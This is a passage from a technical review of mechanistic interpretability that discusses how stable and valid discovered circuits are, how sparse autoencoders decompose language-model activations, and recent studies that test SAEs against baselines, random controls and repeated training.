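added, deleted or replaced examples, where p is the chance of leaving an example out of a run. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. With p = 0.5 it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires runs that each see only a small part of the data.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. But a guarantee that holds when five prompts change does not cover rewording every prompt in the dataset. An edge can also be stable because all the prompts share the same quirk.

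### Several explanations that fit equally well

More data can reduce instability, but it would not help if several circuits explained the behavior equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

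One study found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork had an average of 536 readings of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a unique explanation either. Both of the XOR algorithms tested matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

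The median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they must use the same components for many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

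The count partly reflects a weak criterion. A subnetwork qualified if it computed XOR alone, whatever the rest of the network was doing, so it did not have to be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the model. Having several is harder to accept if the aim is to learn which algorithm the model runs. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so it is unclear how far these results carry over.

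### New samples and new wordings

Some of the best evidence for a stable circuit comes from *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or event. They ran EAP-IG on four models and kept the smallest circuit in each with a faithfulness of at least 85%. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other models.

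Searches on three random samples of sentence pairs produced circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 in every model. The circuits' faithfulness was 86 to 94 percentage points higher than that of random circuits of the same size. Ablating only the 20 highest-scoring edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1, and a new search after removing the whole circuit found no strong backup. This is evidence against the worry that many unrelated circuits would do equally well. These results cover only the sentence pairs on which the model succeeded, slightly less than half of the total.

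They then tested the same circuits on sentences from another dataset, on answers that were names instead of common nouns, and with both changes together. The table shows each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.95 (0.85) | 0.69 (1.00) | 0.05 (0.86) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 (0.92) | 0.83 (1.00) | 0.47 (0.84) |
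| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.17 (0.94) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.33 (0.84) | 0.79 (1.00) | 0.52 (0.94) |

A circuit can be almost identical across samples and still fail here, because changing the seed only selects other sentences from the same template. Every sample contained "The … was … by the", so a circuit that depends on that pattern would appear each time. Agreement across seeds shows that the sample was large enough for this dataset, but not that the dataset represents the task.

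Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this second question more widely. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing active sentences to passive or adding a third person. For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on held-out prompts from the other variants. A circuit failed to transfer if its faithfulness fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the measurements. Across three models there were 136 pairs of variants:

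- in 43 pairs, both circuits transferred;
- in 86, only one did;
- in 7, neither did.

One-way transfer is ambiguous, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. The totals also depend heavily on one task, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. Its prompts list several objects and the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. On another task, continuing a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred.

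The overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of whether they transferred. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all. Even the pairs that didn't transfer had much in common, since the expected overlap between random circuits of that size is only 0.03.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score well by combining two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the specialized circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all of its edges were also in at least one of the specialized circuits. A researcher who thought the mixture was a single task would have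 no reason to suspect from the score that the circuit combined two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore recommend grouping prompts by their edge scores first, then finding a circuit for each group.

### Comparing search methods

Papers have used different prompts, ablations and metrics, so their search methods are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, standardizes these choices. It covers four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt has fixed counterfactuals to patch from, and the final scores come from private test data, which for indirect objects contains names that do not appear in the public data.

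MIB scores a method at ten circuit sizes instead of one. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

CPR rewards methods that find components that help with the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 at half of the circuit sizes and 1.4 at the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as if every circuit matched the model perfectly, but its CMD is 0.4. Circuits with less than 5% of the edges, which interest researchers most, have little influence on either score because they cover only a twentieth of the range.

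Attribution methods did best, along with methods that train a mask to decide which edges to keep. Wu and Barez chose EAP-IG for their own work because it came out as the most effective. MIB also compares ways of locating a variable within an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best in that comparison, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than plain neurons.

Researchers improved on these results within months. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. Non-linear methods produced the large gains in locating variables. Those gains need careful checking, because a flexible enough non-linear map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

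### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit for a whole task does not explain why a model gave a particular answer, so Wu and Barez looked for circuits that do. Existing methods did badly on single prompts, probably because they normally average over many prompts, which removes much of the noise in the gradients. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, EAP-IG recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the indirect-object task as a whole, but less than 50% for individual sentences. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, it needed about a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B's edges to do better than randomly chosen ones.

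The usual faithfulness score also breaks down on single prompts. It divides by the difference between the model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, and for one question this difference can be tiny. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, so

f = (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 2.2.

Wu and Barez instead divide the distance between the circuit and the model by the same difference, then subtract the result from 1. They set the score to 0 if the circuit is further from the model than the corrupted run is. On this question, the circuit is 0.14 from the model and the difference is 0.12, so its score is 0.

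They noticed that searching on a paraphrase of a question sometimes found a good circuit for the original when searching on the original did not. Their method therefore generates many candidate circuits and keeps the best. On average, 1.3% of the edges were enough to recover about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. Choosing the best of many candidates may make this result look better than it is, because a single prompt leaves no held-out data to test the chosen circuit on. The circuit consists of whole attention heads and MLPs, so a researcher still has to find out what information passes between them. A different approach builds single-prompt circuits out of latents, which are often easier to interpret but belong to a second network that only approximates the original.

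## How sparse autoencoders break activations into features

Neurons are smaller units than attention heads and MLPs, but many are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the model's features are overlapping directions that each involve many neurons. A probe can find one of these directions, but only after a researcher has thought of the property and labeled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for many directions at once, without labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* uses this method, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

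Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. This didn't make the neurons interpretable, and they explain why with a model that has a single on/off neuron. The text has one of four equally common features, A to D, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues turned instead to decomposing activations after training.

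### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a language model's saved activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers, one for each latent, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F.

Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and dᵢ is its direction in the model's activation space. Training also sets the encoder vectors eᵢ and the biases cᵢ and b. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimized the average of

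L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. It includes the length of dᵢ because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The researcher chooses the number of latents F, called the width, and the weight λ. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active on each token but makes the reconstruction worse. A greater width allows finer distinctions. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and one with 16,384 had many more. Because the dictionary changes with these settings, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls its directions candidates and warns against treating them as the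 model's one true set of features.

### Three features in two numbers

Suppose again that three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, this time French at (1, 0), code at (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry at (−0.5, −0.87). The table shows the activation when one feature has strength 2, along with the latents of an SAE that has learned these directions.

| Active feature | Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
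|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Poetry | (−1, −1.73) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The activation's first number varies with all three features and its second with two, so both look polysemantic, but each latent responds to only one feature. For code, the encoder computes −1, 2 and −1 along the three directions, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The decoder then multiplies the second direction by 2, which restores the activation.

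The sparsity penalty is needed to reach this answer. The three directions add up to zero, so latents of 1, 3 and 1 rebuild the code activation as well as 0, 2 and 0 do. The penalty is 5λ for the first set and 2λ for the second, so minimizing the loss leads to the second.

Features that are active together still interfere. If the French and code features both have strength 1, the SAE finds the right features but estimates each one's strength as only 0.5.

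### What the newer variants change

The penalty also makes latents too weak, even when only one feature is active. For a feature of strength 2 and a direction of length 1, the loss at latent value f is (2 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the latent is 1.8. The ReLU causes a similar problem because the encoder needs a negative bias to set weak readings to zero. A bias of −0.5 removes a reading of 0.3 but also lowers a reading of 2 to 1.5.

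JumpReLU sets latent activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0 and an activation of 2 stays at 2. The training penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how strong they are, so it doesn't shrink strong activations.

TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero. This removes the need for a penalty and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly, instead of searching for the λ that produces it. For example, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, used k = 64. But TopK gives every token the same number of latents. Suppose one token has readings of 5, 4, 3 and 0.2 and another has 2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With k = 2, TopK drops the 3 from the first token and keeps the 0.3 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest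 readings across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so k is only the average number of latents per token.

In a wide dictionary, a latent for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" if a separate latent for lions already covers the first letter, which leaves the general latent with arbitrary gaps. Matryoshka SAEs address this by reconstructing the activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the smaller ones. The first reconstruction doesn't use the specialized latents, so the latents in the small group have to stay general.

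It is hard to tell how much such refinements help. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction.

### How latents get their labels

Training gives each latent a direction but no label. To label a latent, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. They can also compare its direction with the model's output vectors to see which tokens it makes more likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent that is highly active on a passage about cooking starch and raises the scores of "food", "Foods" and "products".

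Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers have a language model read the examples and write a description. A second model, or another copy of the first, then predicts from the description alone where the latent will be active in new text. Bricken and colleagues scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity on 540 tokens. Other tests score only predictions of whether the latent is active. On one of these, Chanin measured an average score of 0.839 for an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source version of this process with several scoring methods that need less compute, and found latents much more interpretable than neurons.

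A description can score well and still be nearly useless for working out what the model is doing. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether descriptions could replace the encoder. In its tests on Gemma 2 9B, about 50 of 131,000 latents were active on a given token. Using the descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified 42% of the active latents and about 90% of the inactive ones. That means 21 correct detections and some 13,000 false ones, so only about one in 600 of the latents it flagged would be active. EleutherAI estimates that Llama would have to identify at least 99.9% of the inactive latents correctly for the replacement to work. Llama's predictions of how strong the active latents were also correlated only weakly with the true values, at 0.1 to 0.2.

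Descriptions based only on the strongest examples did worse, identifying 34% of active latents, probably because weaker examples are more varied. Because a score for predicting when a latent is active does not measure how the latent affects the output, the open-source pipeline includes a separate score for the effects of changing a latent.

### The studies of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and an SAE trained on a second model with a different seed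 had a very similar latent (correlation 0.91).

These examples were hand-picked, so one of the researchers also rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, with anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. An SAE can also pick up patterns that come from the text rather than from what the model has learned. To test for this, the team trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

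Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they held this latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

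Templeton and colleagues ran more varied tests on a latent for errors in code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and other invalid operations. Holding it at a high value made the model report an error in correct code, and holding it at a negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. They concede that they could not rigorously measure how often a latent stays inactive when the concept in its label is present.

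### Finding what nobody had specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods do better with concepts a researcher can name in advance. The three base64 latents are a small example. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. Bricken and colleagues eventually noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text, a category they had not thought to look for.

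Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found latents that track whether a model recognizes a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent in Gemma Scope they computed

separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active,

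and the reverse for unknown entities. They then chose the latents whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The known-entity latent is active on "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent on "20 Angry Men". This was not pure discovery, since the researchers had labeled the entities before they searched. They did not know beforehand that a single latent would work for all four types.

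To test for a causal effect, researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer almost every time, far more often than adding random latents did. Removing the direction from the model's weights made the model decline much less often. Adding the direction also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which may be how it interferes with recalling facts. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

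In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated these tests and reached a more skeptical conclusion. The latents separated known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, and steering raised the share of unanswered questions from 33% to 79%. But steering added a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. When Che and Li instead set the unknown-entity latent to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Setting the latent to the value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points when they changed only the last token of the name. Most of the original effect therefore seems to require changes to later tokens as well.

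The researchers also copied each latent's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. Copying the unknown-entity latent reproduced 12% of the difference in behavior, and copying the known-entity latent reproduced 5%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. In another test, the model answered more accurately when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than the rare abbreviation "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from one question to the other recovered nearly all of the 11-point gain, but copying the known-entity latent recovered none of it.

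So the activation contains information that the model uses, and the single latent captures little of it. Other latents may hold the rest. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from the difference of class means eliminated 61% of the difference in behavior, compared with 7% and 20% for the two latents. Other directions can also detect a property well without controlling the model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that perfectly identified made-up entities such as "Norlandia" lowered the scores of words used to decline, and removing it left the model's prediction unchanged. Che and Li's results are also a reason for caution about the Claude experiments, in which the researchers held latents at three to ten times their normal maximum.

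### Reconstruction error, dead latents and cost

The reconstruction x̂ is never exactly x. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which may leave up to a third unexplained. But variance is a poor guide to importance, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output. A better test is to run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts text. Bricken and colleagues reported

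loss recovered = 1 − (increase in loss with x̂) / (increase in loss with the MLP set to zero),

which was 79% for their main SAE and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents. These figures sound better than they are, since deleting a whole layer is an easy standard to beat. EleutherAI cites a more telling comparison for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Using its reconstructions made the model predict text about as poorly as a model trained with 90% less compute. An explanation in terms of latents leaves out whatever the model was doing with the missing part.

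Many latents also stop activating during training and are then called dead. In the Claude SAEs, about 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. That left about 2.6 million working latents in the middle SAE and 12 million in the largest. Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents so that they respond to activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Newer SAEs often add a second loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error, x − x̂.

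The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, and both should increase with a larger compute budget. Checking the labels can cost even more than training. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using a language model to predict the activations of 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000. Each SAE covers only one place in the model, so tracing a computation through the layers requires many SAEs, or sparse networks trained to approximate the layers themselves.

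## How sparse autoencoders fare against baselines and repeated training

Researchers at first judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly by how well they reconstructed activations and how easily someone could describe their latents. An SAE could do well on both without finding the features a model uses. In 2025 and 2026, researchers therefore compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, retrained the SAEs with new seeds, and replaced the language model's weights or the SAE's dictionary with random numbers.

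### Probing with latents

If a single latent tracks a concept, training a probe only requires finding that latent, rather than setting a weight for each of an activation's thousands of entries. This should help most when training data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a logistic regression on them.

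They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations. For each task, they used validation data to choose a method and reported only that method's test score. Adding SAE probes to the candidate methods lowered this score slightly when data was plentiful and balanced, and didn't improve it under the harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
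|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Only 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test prompts translated or reworded | Often worse than logistic regression |

One latent that failed under covariate shift was described as "mentions of living rooms" and was used to detect the phrase "living room". Its AUROC was 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French prompts, because it did not activate on the French translation at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude did respond in several languages, so a description that leaves out the language can be right for one latent and wrong for another.

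Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that this was because the baseline was weak. The Anthropic team took each latent's highest value across all tokens and did the same for each entry of the activation in the baseline, even though individual entries mean little. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed the baseline 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when they took the highest value across tokens, but fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use an attention probe.

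SAEs also exposed labeling errors in a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but logistic regression exposed the same kind of error. One SAE latent's predictions often differed from the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On sentences that a vote of three language models judged mislabeled, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones.

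In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published negative results on SAEs and said in the title of its update that it was "deprioritising SAE research". Chanin describes the results, on a safety-relevant probing task, as echoing both the study of 113 tasks and the AxBench benchmark, where SAEs steered models less well than simple methods did. Two of the update's authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on that study, so the two results are not fully independent. The team still released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, later that year.

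### Retraining with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for their initial weights. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent with one in the other SAE to maximize the average cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They called a latent shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

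By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, while two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an SAE still had no match in any of the others. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single training run therefore misses patterns that another run would find.

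The overlap between training runs depends a lot on the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than the newer TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Barez and colleagues say that frequent and semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in each of two separately trained models.

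Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They scored each latent in one SAE by the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar direction. The average score was about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Much longer training reduced this unstable group only to about 8% of latents.

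Removing a set of stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable set was larger because unstable latents are active less often. Of the descriptions of unstable latents, 39% mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The unstable latents covered nearly the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not simply noise. A model might use a plane to represent a property such as the day of the week. An SAE can describe positions in that plane with many different sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. The researchers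 do not claim that all instability in real models has this cause.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, seem to contradict the finding that stable latents matter more. They ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text without them. In five models, including GPT-2, only 5–11% of the top 50 latents recurred when training was repeated with a new seed, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary.

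The cause is that a few entries of the residual stream in these models take enormous values on certain tokens, so 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many combinations of latents whose components in other directions cancel out, and each seed produces a different combination. Removing one of these latents upsets the cancellation, which makes the latent look very important. Such latents make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they would rarely appear in the random samples that Gerasimov and colleagues removed, which probably explains the disagreement.

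Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred, but the figure for whole dictionaries stayed at 44–68%. The repair therefore makes the ranking usable but leaves most of the instability.

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. If it accounts for 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance leaves only 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% of the total unexplained. For Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

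### Random models and random dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had used a one-layer model with shuffled weights as a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested whether the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

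Scores were close to chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test can give low scores. In the other random models, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so a latent can respond to that token and receive an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but in random models this range did not grow. A high description score therefore shows that a latent follows a regular pattern in the text, but not that the model learned that pattern.

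Stability across seeds is a better control than the accuracy of latents' descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still had accurate descriptions, but hardly any were stable across seeds.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. Another did the same with the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with 160 latents active. The editing test measures whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others, such as its language.

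| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as well on descriptions (0.88 against 0.90) and on probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on the usual metrics do not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

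That conclusion holds up, but the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's activations, which have more than 2,000 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each latent can still learn a good deal. The fully frozen SAEs are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. But on probing, a frozen decoder matched full training at one sparsity setting, with both scoring 0.70. With over 73,000 latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

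The same researchers also made synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. TopK thus found the most true features in these tests, although it is less stable across seeds than ReLU on real models, so a stable dictionary isn't necessarily correct.

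### Splitting and absorption

Whether a word starts with L is a useful test case because anyone can check the answer. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained probes on the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs and limited how many latents each probe could use. Adding a second latent hardly improved the score for N but raised it markedly for L, because the SAE had divided the property between two latents, which is known as feature splitting. Such a split could be harmless, for example with one latent for capital L and another for lowercase.

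Absorption, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs address, is harder to notice. For example, a latent for "lion" fires in place of the one for "starts with L". The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is their sum. Two latents along these directions would each have strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same activation with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. In a TopK SAE, the single latent also uses one of the k active latents instead of two.

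A researcher who monitored the general latent would miss "lion", and removing that latent to erase the first letter would not erase it from "lion". According to *A is for Absorption*, wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption, so adding latents did not solve the problem.

Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a single complete list of the smallest pieces from which a model builds its activations. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the evidence: latents change with dictionary size, and researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose add that a "meta-SAE", a second SAE trained on the first one's directions, can break latents into more specific parts. This should not be possible if latents were the smallest pieces. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of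 the features a model truly uses.

### An audit of SAEBench

Developers compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of them with three tests: whether scores stay the same when one repeats the evaluation, whether they separate different SAEs as training proceeds, and whether they track the truth on synthetic data. Two evaluations did especially badly:

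- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to one probe, such as a probe for one profession, and checks that this hurts the probe more than it hurts those for other professions.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when one removes the latents for gender.

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged SAE. With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.083, almost as large as the average score, before one run of each could reliably separate them. For a newer probing evaluation, based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, a difference of only 0.004 was enough when it used one latent.

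Chanin then scored SAEs at many points during training. When the evaluation removed 500 latents, TPP and SCR both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents.

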